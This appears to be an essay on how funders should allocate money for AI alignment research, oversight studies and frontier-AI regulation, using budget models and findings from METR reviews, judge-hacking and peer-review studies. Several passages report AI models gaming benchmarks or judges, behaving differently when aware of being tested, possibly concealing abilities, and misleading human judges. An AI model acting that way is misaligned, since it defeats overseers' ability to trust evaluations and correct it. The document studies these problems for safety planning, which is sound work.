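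Checking also takes time. Carlsmith warns that developers could fail even with a trustworthy AI researcher if they don't give it enough time, computing power or staff. He sees no clever way around this, so he considers restraint very important.

If people would need 20 years to make the next system safe, a six-month delay would give them one-fortieth of that time. If AI can do the same work 20 times faster, and people can check it as it arrives, the job takes a year and the delay covers half of it. A short delay can therefore do more good if checking is easy. If checking is hard, a short delay mainly postpones the danger, and people may need a halt lasting many years.

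Developers have to act on what they find, even when it costs them money. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning after a series of misalignment incidents, so companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily. But Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

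Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that Anthropic's promise of access for outside evaluators such as METR will achieve much, because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too socially close to AI companies. A regulator with legal powers would solve the problem of authority, but it would still need enough independent staff.

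### What a regulator can measure

Computing power is relatively easy to measure because chips are physical objects and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. In 100 days the chips do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. An inspector who knows the number of chips and how long they ran can estimate the size of a training run without understanding the model.

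A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that requires the full limit today will require an eighth of it in three years. Christiano's proposed halt on work to improve algorithms would address this, but it would be harder to enforce, because a few researchers testing an idea are much easier to hide than a data centre.

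The speed of AI research is harder to measure from outside. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Amodei now wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. But when a UK parliamentary committee asked about METR's findings, Anthropic would not provide the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify. A speed limit would therefore need inspectors with a legal right to see such evidence.

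Outsiders can also confirm how a model scored on a test, but the score may not show how it behaves elsewhere. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator could confirm every number in the audit without learning whether the model is aligned.

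Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because it learned in training to game the benchmark. She also finds companies' safety claims too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, so she wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge both the company and the investigators.

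### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Two of these are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to conceal strong abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

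In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

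The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither.

Limited capabilities are reassuring only until the models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal that the tests missed, and a 1% chance that a model with such a goal could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model is just as likely to have such a goal, but the chance that it could then cause a catastrophe is 30%, the overall risk rises to 3%.

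The evidence about capabilities is also getting weaker. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But with much fuller access than before, it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

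### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in its December article *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

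The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest on outside evaluation because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a large part of the time Irving expects before superintelligence.

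Requiring evaluations doesn't guarantee the money to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that an earlier blueprint's requirement to test models before release would have force only if CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If each of the roughly five frontier developers released a major model every two months, and a team needed six weeks to assess one, CAISI would need four teams working all year.

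### Could a pause work, and who would write the rules?

Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a global pause, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. His argument is a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against a rule that binds everyone.

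Such a rule has some support inside the companies. *DW11's Shortform* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing automated AI development. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed, but no chief executives had. The letter shows that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't show that governments could enforce a slowdown.

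Funding these tools can make sense even if a pause is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments will want a pause in the next few years, and having the tools ready would raise the chance that it holds from 20% to 50%. The tools would add three percentage points to the overall chance of a successful pause. If the tools take years to develop, someone has to pay for them before most governments are interested.

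A donor can also fund a successful campaign for a bill that leaves people less safe. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still considered it net-negative as written because it would override so many state AI laws. Mowshowitz had a similar objection to a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, which he did not think was clearly better than passing nothing.

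But Bullock and Mowshowitz could identify the harmful provisions from the drafts, before Congress had passed anything. All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. A funder can reduce the risk of backing a bad rule by paying independent lawyers to look for harmful provisions before it pays anyone to campaign.

It is harder to predict whether a rule will work than to check whether it is well drafted. Nobody can test a treaty in an experiment first, and experts disagree about how companies and governments would respond. People judging AI-written policy proposals face the same difficulty as they do with conceptual alignment research.

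### Which governance grants depend on the premise

Most work on slowing or stopping development doesn't depend on whether checking AI work is easier than doing it. Inspectors can count chips and lawyers can draft treaties without knowing whether any model is aligned. Rules that require companies to keep complete records, report incidents and publish test results are also useful either way. Such records would help catch a missed check if checking is easy, and could provide evidence for a longer halt if it is hard.

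Liability depends less than advance approval does on AI work being easier to check than to do, because a court judges a company after harm has happened. The Institute for Security and Technology says the blueprint it reviewed mentioned liability only as a general principle, so a donor could pay lawyers to draft a workable standard. But the threat of a lawsuit would do little to protect against a catastrophe that left no functioning courts.

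If regulators have to decide that a system is aligned before they approve it, licensing depends on the premise that checking AI work is easier than doing it. If they can't judge the evidence, a licence may give the public false confidence. A funder who expects checking to be hard could instead support rules that prohibit systems with certain dangerous abilities, whatever the developer says about their alignment. Regulators would still need good tests for those abilities, including abilities a model might conceal.

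Governments can halt AI development without being able to recognise an aligned system, but they need some way to decide when to end the halt. The value of grants for planning that decision depends heavily on whether checking AI work is easier than doing it. A funder could pay researchers to work out in advance what evidence would justify restarting, and to test whether reviewers using those criteria can reject persuasive but unsound safety arguments. Without this work, officials under pressure to restart might accept the first convincing argument they hear.

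## Spending that pays off under either answer

Some grants are worth making whether or not checking AI-written research is easier than doing it. To find them, a funder can ask whether someone who firmly believes checking is easier and someone who firmly doubts it would both put their next dollar into the grant, and whether its result would be useful whichever of them was right.

The first question is about the next dollar because a grant competes with whatever else each person could fund. In the earlier example, the field spends $90 million on research that works only if checking is easy and $10 million on research that works only if it is hard. Suppose the believer is 95% sure that checking is easy and the doubter is 95% sure that it is hard. Returns are logarithmic, and a shared project, such as a training programme, has a weight of 0.6, as in the budget model. The believer would fund the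 shared project until it had about $57 million. The doubter would stop at about $6 million, because beyond that point they would expect another dollar to do more in research for the hard-checking case, which has only $10 million.

The second question excludes grants that both people like for incompatible reasons. For example, both might pay for a public debate about the premise because each expects to win, but neither would change any grants afterwards.

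### Measuring the gap between checking and doing

A study of how much easier it is to check AI work than to do it is worth funding whichever side is right. People who think checking is easier expect the study to justify handing more research to AI, while those who doubt it expect the study to justify slowing down. Funders learn where to move money in either case.

To run such a study, researchers would need tasks whose answers they know but the judges don't. They could plant flaws in sound papers or use finished but unpublished projects, much as Bowkis and colleagues propose. Some papers should stay unaltered, since a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The tasks should come from several fields, such as machine-learning experiments, theory, conceptual arguments about alignment, and policy.

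Conceptual work is the hardest to include because so little of it has a known answer. Comparing two versions of the same piece partly solves this problem. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one added flaw. The original doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the altered version is worse. People who examined a sample estimated that 86% of the 1,858 pairs were valid, so pairs made this way still need checking.

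Some judges would work alone and others with AI help. All of them should give a verdict and a confidence level at the start, before any help, and again at the end. Carro and colleagues did this in their debate experiments, and chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. This let them see whether help corrected people who were wrong or misled people who were right. Judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could act only on confident verdicts, though that would leave much of the work unjudged.

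The work itself should come from two kinds of AI. One does the task as well as it can, and the other has learned in training to win the judges' approval. The second kind matters because training on approval can teach a model to exploit its judge, as it did in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

Finally, some people should do the tasks from scratch. If a reviewer catches 70% of flaws in two hours, that doesn't support the premise that checking is easier unless doing the work equally well would have been harder.

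Such a study is affordable, at about $1.8 million plus the cost of preparing the tasks and running the models. An experiment needs about 290 independent verdicts in each group to reliably distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%. Comparing judges with and without help, across two kinds of AI and four fields, requires 16 groups, or about 4,700 verdicts. At two hours each and $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's researchers paid in their comparison of humans and agents, the verdicts would cost $1.4 million. 400 seven-hour attempts to do the tasks from scratch would add $420,000 at the same rate.

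### What existing measurements show

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between checking and doing. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. A computational gap exists where a solution is easier to verify than to find, as with many mathematical problems. An aesthetic gap exists where people can recognise great prose they could never write. Alignment research probably depends more on the computational and aesthetic gaps, but the factual gap is the easiest to measure.

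Researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and when later trained on unrelated facts, they kept that ability better than the ability to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. An AI reviewer with the same weakness might approve a paper that relies on a finding later work has overturned.

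Davidson and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about basketball games from 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. On average it therefore judged 84% of scores correctly. Comparing 84% with 50% exaggerates the gap, because tossing a coin gets half of such judgements right, while almost nobody can guess a basketball score. If the model recognised a share k of the scores and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be

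k + (1 − k)/2

which equals 84% when k is 68%. The gap is then 18 percentage points instead of 34. Any study a funder commissions should correct for guessing in some such way.

Language models can also judge stories better than they write them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories and pick the best. GPT-5.2 usually preferred the chosen story to a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. Using this ability in training was harder. When the researchers rewarded a model for meeting a fixed list of criteria, its score rose steadily but its stories did not consistently improve. Adding the criteria one at a time worked much better, and human readers preferred the resulting model's writing to the original's in 70.5% of comparisons.

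Checking professional work takes longer, relative to doing it, than Leike's example of conference papers suggests. Experts in *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real work tasks, spent an average of 109 minutes assessing an AI's output. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares this with the 404 minutes an expert needed to do a task, so checking took 27% as long as doing, compared with about 1% in Leike's example. If experts review everything, AI can make this work at most 3.7 times faster, even if it produces each draft instantly. A quick review may still miss serious errors.

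One case from mathematics is more favourable. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes reviewing an AI-assisted solution to a problem that had been open for nearly 15 years. The review was extremely tedious, but it took far less work than producing the proof from scratch would have.

AI reviewers may have the opposite problem. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of research tools, concludes that AI systems are better at producing research-like work than at verifying its scientific validity. This doesn't quite contradict the premise that checking is easier than doing, since producing something that looks like research is easier than producing sound research. But it is a reason to doubt how much AI reviewers would help a human judge.

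Tests with planted errors show how much an AI reviewer's detection rate depends on the field and the type of mistake. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table gives the share of each type of error caught by the AI reviewer that did best on that type.

| Type of error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
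|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citation | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Wrong number | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Faulty mathematics | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General, such as an abstract that contradicts the paper | 82.2% | 84.4% |

Most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered papers. The choice of model mattered most. With the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. A single average score for "AI-assisted review" would hide these differences, so a funder should ask for results by field and by type of error.

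Missing information may be the hardest flaw to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. A safety argument that leaves out an important test has the same kind of flaw. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, though, and pooling reviewers' objections probably produces more of them.

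Training a model to win approval makes judging harder. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a small model trained on school mathematics problems to satisfy a judge model about six times its size. The judge's approval rate rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger judge, approval rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed the same. Across 12 combinations of models, better judges were generally fooled less. The models were tiny by current standards, and Wang could not separate the effects of the judge's skill and the gap between judge and producer. A larger study could separate them by varying both the judges' expertise and the producer's ability.

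People's approval can mislead in similar ways. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges consulted a single AI that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges made mistakes because the AI obscured the relevant evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised evaluators' satisfaction and made models use more empty, evasive and misleading language.

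None of these studies combines expert judges, AI help, persuasive producers and people doing the work from scratch in one experiment. Of the studies with human judges, the one by Carro and colleagues comes closest, but its judges were members of the public choosing between two statements. Kenton and colleagues warn that results from mathematics may not apply to tasks that involve value judgements or outputs people find difficult to evaluate.

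### What an answer would be worth

The value of information is how much better a decision becomes, on average, if a question is answered first. In the budget model, a funder who is 70% confident that checking is easy splits its money 70/30 under logarithmic returns. If it knew the answer, it would give everything to the right line. That line would get 1/0.7 times as much money if checking is easy, and 1/0.3 times as much if it is hard. The average gain is

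0.7 × ln(1/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) ≈ 0.61

Since e^0.61 is about 1.84, a perfect answer does as much good as multiplying the budget by 1.84. The funder could spend up to 46% of its budget on getting that answer and be no worse off than if it had guessed.

Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not checking is easy. There is a 62% chance it would report that checking is easy, which would raise the funder's confidence that it is from 70% to 90%. The opposite result would lower that confidence to 37%. If the funder splits its money by the new figure, the study does as much good, on average, as increasing the budget by 18%. The funder should pay at most about 15% of the original budget for it.

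| How often the study is right | Worth under logarithmic returns, as a share of the budget | Worth under linear returns |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 70% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 22% |
| 100% | 46% | 30% |

Under linear returns, a study that is right 70% of the time has no value to the funder. Even a finding that checking is hard would lower the funder's confidence that checking is easier only to 50%, which is no reason to move money. Under logarithmic returns, every change in confidence shifts the best split a little.

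If a study is worth up to 15% of a budget, a $1.8 million study is justified for a budget above $12 million. Someone who is 95% sure of either answer should pay only about 4%, which would justify the study for a budget of nearly $50 million. So people firmly on either side could fund it if they control enough money and returns diminish quickly. If returns are linear, neither side would fund it, because a study that is 80% reliable could not change their minds enough to change how they spend.

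A single funder also has to consider what others are spending. The funder with $20 million in the earlier example planned to give it all to research for the hard-checking case. If an 80% reliable study indicated that checking is easy, this funder would move most of its money, so the study is worth up to about $3.4 million to it. If all funders allocated their combined $120 million based on the result, the study would be worth up to $18 million. Funders therefore have good reason to share the cost and publish the result.

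### Why the real value is lower

A result may not transfer to stronger models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is no better than a coin toss for the models funders will eventually need to oversee. The study's accuracy then falls from 80% to 65%, and its value falls from 15% of the budget to less than 4%.

Measurements of AI reviewers go out of date quickly. In Ebadian and colleagues' test, a model got credit for a pair of designs only if it chose the sound one in both orders of presentation, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 43% of pairs and the newer Claude Opus 5 for 78%. Reviewers with AI help may therefore do better next year than a study finds today, although the AI producing the work will improve too.

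A funder can reduce this problem by paying for tests at several levels of model ability, to see whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Researchers should also keep some tasks secret and repeat the tests when new models appear. A trend still might not continue, especially if later models learn to recognise when they are being tested.

Delay also lowers the study's value. If the study takes a year and the funder plans to spend its budget evenly over two years, half the money will be gone before the result arrives, so the study is worth roughly half as much.

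Even an accurate study is no use to funders unless it changes how they spend money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. According to a summary of Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither side moved much, even after hearing new information and the opposing arguments. They disagreed partly about the distant future and about who had the burden of proof, and no experiment could have settled those questions quickly.

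Researchers who run studies with their opponents sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done this whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory held. Learning this would be useful in alignment, where some research may be easy to check and the rest hard.

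Before paying for a study, funders could write down how they would divide their money after each possible result. If the division is the same every time, they should not buy the study. Both sides of the dispute could also agree on the tasks and scoring in advance, so the losing side can't easily dismiss the result. A study that reports on each field separately may be worth more than the calculation suggests, because it would let a funder move money within a line of research as well as between lines.

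### Trained researchers

Every line of research needs people. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which brings people into AI safety. Kairos runs SPAR, which matches newcomers with research mentors, and Pathfinder, which supports university groups. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people. The grant will also pay for workshops, a shared database of candidates and an incubator for new organisations. Some workshops cover biosecurity, so not all of the money supports alignment.

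Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It used to think its most promising participants would need one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. If that is right, training can help even if very powerful AI is only two or three years away. But the estimate covers only the most promising participants, and Kairos can't be sure how many of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway.

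Training researchers is about equally useful under either answer, because people can change research areas. If checking is easy, someone still has to do it, and if it is hard, work that people do and understand themselves becomes more valuable. But trainees go where there are mentors and jobs, which are probably more plentiful in experimental work on current models, so the spending favours the case where checking is easy. A funder could reserve places for theory and governance to correct this, and could ask Kairos what kind of work its 80 people now do.

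Kairos argues that the field now needs generalists, who can start and run projects, more than it needs researchers. Funding generalists is probably the investment that depends least on whether checking AI work is easier than doing it, since a theory institute and an oversight lab both need managers.

Experienced researchers take longer to train. Resolution thinks alignment spending is limited partly by a shortage of people who could help found new organisations. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and it worries that recruiting senior researchers will leave those people with fewer opportunities. It suggests positions like postdoctoral fellowships for younger researchers with their own ideas. These would suit a doubter especially well, because they give people time to develop judgement that doesn't come from an AI.

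### Computing power and access to models

Spending on computing power makes more sense if checking AI work is easier than doing it. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successfully automating research, which requires heavy paid use of AI models. It first planned to raise $100 million to $150 million, and would seek at least ten times more if it can show that many parallel investigations work. Someone who firmly doubts that checking is easier would not pay for so much AI-written research without some way to tell which of it is sound.

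Both sides could support funding computing power for experiments on how oversight fails. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models whose weights are public (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Its suggested topics include when models learn to exploit their rewards and whether they learn to interfere with oversight. Researchers can retrain open-weight models themselves, so credits like these could help create the persuasive producers for a gap study. A funder who wants to stay neutral should provide computing power on the condition that it is used for questions like these.

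Checking tools, like computing power, are more useful if checking is easier than doing the work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI look for possible errors in solutions and then check each suspected error repeatedly. Compared with taking a majority vote among several AI verdicts, this reduced the number of invalid solutions experts had to review by 46% on average, without rejecting more valid ones. This saves experts work wherever they can judge the remaining solutions. If checking is hard, the solutions that get through may be the ones with flaws that neither the AI nor the experts can find.

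Access to the strongest models is useful under either answer, because without it nobody outside the companies that build them can test whether a result transfers to those models. Resolution predicts that some models will stay unavailable to the public for long periods, and that companies may not share them with outside groups that lack good security. In some cases, the company may not be the only one deciding who gets access.

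Security is expensive for small groups. If a secure facility cost $3 million a year, it would cost $300,000 per researcher for a group of ten, but $30,000 per researcher if a hundred shared it. Resolution gives this as one reason to build a large organisation. If the companies accepted the arrangement, a funder could instead pay for a facility that several small groups share, which would preserve more variety in research.

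Both sides need access, but in practice it favours some views. Agent foundations researchers can do much of their work without it, and a company may be slower to admit people who want to show that its oversight fails. The terms of the access agreement matter as much as the security. Anthropic didn't use its right to veto METR's review, but another company might use a similar right. A funder could require that outside researchers be free to publish unfavourable results, except for information that would be dangerous to release.

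### Published negative results

Unpublished failures make weak methods look good. Suppose 20 teams test an oversight method that doesn't work, and each has a 20% chance of a misleading success. On average, four teams will get one. If only those four publish, a funder sees four successes and no failures. Paying all 20 teams to publish would help people who believe checking AI work is easier than doing it avoid a bad method, and would give people who doubt it evidence to cite.

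Thinking Machines Lab says negative or impossibility results can help establish the limits of lasting safety measures. Resolution stays independent partly because it can be more vocal about such results from outside an AI company. By default, it will publish openly and quickly, after checking whether the work could be misused.

Publishing more negative results is neutral in principle, but at first it will probably tilt the evidence towards those who doubt that checking AI work is easier than doing it. A failed oversight experiment usually produces a number that anyone can read, whereas a theorist who gives up on a definition of agency may leave no record of the attempt. A funder could reduce this imbalance by paying theorists to write up which approaches they abandoned and why, and by requiring experimental grantees to agree in advance to publish their results.

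## How funders judge research they cannot easily check

A grantmaker reading an application is in much the same position as an overseer reading an AI's research. In both cases, the author knows more than the reader and wants the reader's approval. Christiano's objection that people can also write persuasive but mistaken proposals applies to applicants. Grantmakers have some advantages, because few applicants want to sabotage the field, and a grantmaker can call an applicant's former colleagues or follow their work for years.

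A funder's view on whether checking AI work is easier than doing it should affect how it selects grants as well as which research it supports. Suppose a funder supports agent foundations research because it doubts that people can judge AI-written ideas about agency. If it then picks grantees by having a panel score short summaries of their ideas, it is relying on much the same ability it doubts people have.

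### How far experts agree about safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. Four researchers first scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

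Nobody knew which proposals were better, so Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the pair who had not heard that person's discussion. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons met that condition.

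The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, though only 50 pairs allowed this check, according to the discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong.

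The 77% figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases. When strongly confident researchers compared proposals that answered different questions, at most about one comparison in six had a gap of two points. A funder ranking applications would mostly be comparing proposals that were closer together.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then

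q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which makes q about 87%. The same formula turns 53% agreement into 62% accuracy. Experts who share a mistaken belief could agree just as often and be right much less.

Suppose a funder looks for the best of 64 proposals by comparing them two at a time and dropping the loser. The best one has to win six comparisons. If judges are right 87% of the time, it has a 43% chance of winning them all, and if they are right 62% of the time, a 6% chance. Real funders would do somewhat better, because the best proposal would usually meet much weaker ones in the early rounds. Few funders need the single best proposal, but if one project is worth far more than the rest, they could easily miss it.

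Some of the disagreement would be easy to fix. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or did not know about earlier work. One reader of the study worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time would help less with the 44% of disagreements that came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, or from different views of what makes a project worthwhile.

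All these proposals were for experiments, which should be the easiest kind of alignment research to judge. Experts probably agree even less about conceptual work, though the study didn't test that.

### Whether AI can help choose

The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the weakest matched about 41%. A model guessing on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable was barely distinguishable from guessing. None of the other models, including later ones such as Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than guessing.

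Some of the labels in this test are wrong, so a perfect judge would not score 100% either. If the experts are right 87% of the time, it would match 87% of their labels. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes the general point that low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any other judge can match them. The comparison also favours the researchers, because they could discuss the proposals and the models could not.

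The models did poorly partly because, on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable matched 69% of the labels on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it matched only about a quarter on these 18. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A foundation's call for proposals resembles such a question, so a funder that uses AI to sort applications should try leaving the call out. Otherwise the AI may favour applicants who repeat the funder's own priorities.

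AI does much better when experiments can show who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how well they chose and interpreted experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt's score with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

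A funder could therefore ask AI whether an experiment would answer the applicant's question, and leave people to decide whether the question matters.

### Evidence from peer review in other fields

Science funders and conferences have struggled with the same problem for decades. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers of NeurIPS sent about 170 of their 1,678 submissions to two separate committees in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, this time without the committees knowing that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

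The 77% agreement that Leike cites comes from the second experiment. But one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The table shows what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
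| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Reviewers did little better than chance at picking the top few papers. In the strictest case, one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. A funder that can support only a few per cent of its applicants should expect the outcome to depend a lot on luck.

Grant review scores also predict results poorly. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a study of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a grant that led to a highly cited paper had a better review score than one that didn't only 52% of the time. An Australian study simulated review by different reviewers and found that 59% of the 620 funded projects would sometimes have missed out. Scores predicted citations moderately well at one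 biology funder, but a review of 105 studies concluded that they are weak predictors at best and biased against innovative work.

Most of these studies cover the outcomes only of projects that were funded. A panel might be good at rejecting hopeless proposals but bad at ranking the rest, and such studies would show only the bad ranking. Haining Wang avoided this problem by following 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, another machine-learning conference. If the conference had accepted a tenth more papers, choosing the extra ones by their average score would have found more highly cited work than choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. The difference was 7.75 percentile points, and relying on the one enthusiastic reviewer worked about as well as a lottery.

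Averaging reviewers' scores therefore helps, even with few reviewers. In one study, the average score predicted a funding board's decision much better than a single reviewer's score did, but adding reviewers beyond four helped little. Meetings add less than people tend to expect. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Baig and colleagues' figures of 53% before discussion and 49% after it fit this pattern.

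Alignment funders can use this evidence about how much reviewers disagree, but they have less reason to trust that the average score reflects a proposal's value. Citations are a rough measure of success in any field, and in a small one they may mostly show which assumptions people share. Medical research is eventually tested on patients, but people may not learn whether an alignment method works on AI beyond human ability until a developer has relied on it. A bad grant can also do harm beyond the wasted money if a developer trusts the result.

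### Methods of selection

Different ways of choosing grants require different kinds of checking. In the table, a believer accepts that alignment research is easier to check than to do, and a doubter rejects this.

| Method | What the funder or its judges must check | When it suits a believer | When it suits a doubter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The proposal | Reviewers know what a successful result would look like | The aim is only to remove clear errors |
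| Backing people by track record | Earlier work and how the person did it | The person has strong public results in alignment | The earlier work was in a field where mistakes come to light |
| Regranting | The people who will choose the grants | They know applicants the funder can't reach | They disagree enough to miss different things |
| Prizes | The finished result | The goal is a proof, a test or a working tool | The goal is to refute a safety claim |
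| Partial lottery | Whether a proposal meets a minimum standard | Several proposals are nearly tied | Reviewers can spot nonsense but can't rank the rest |

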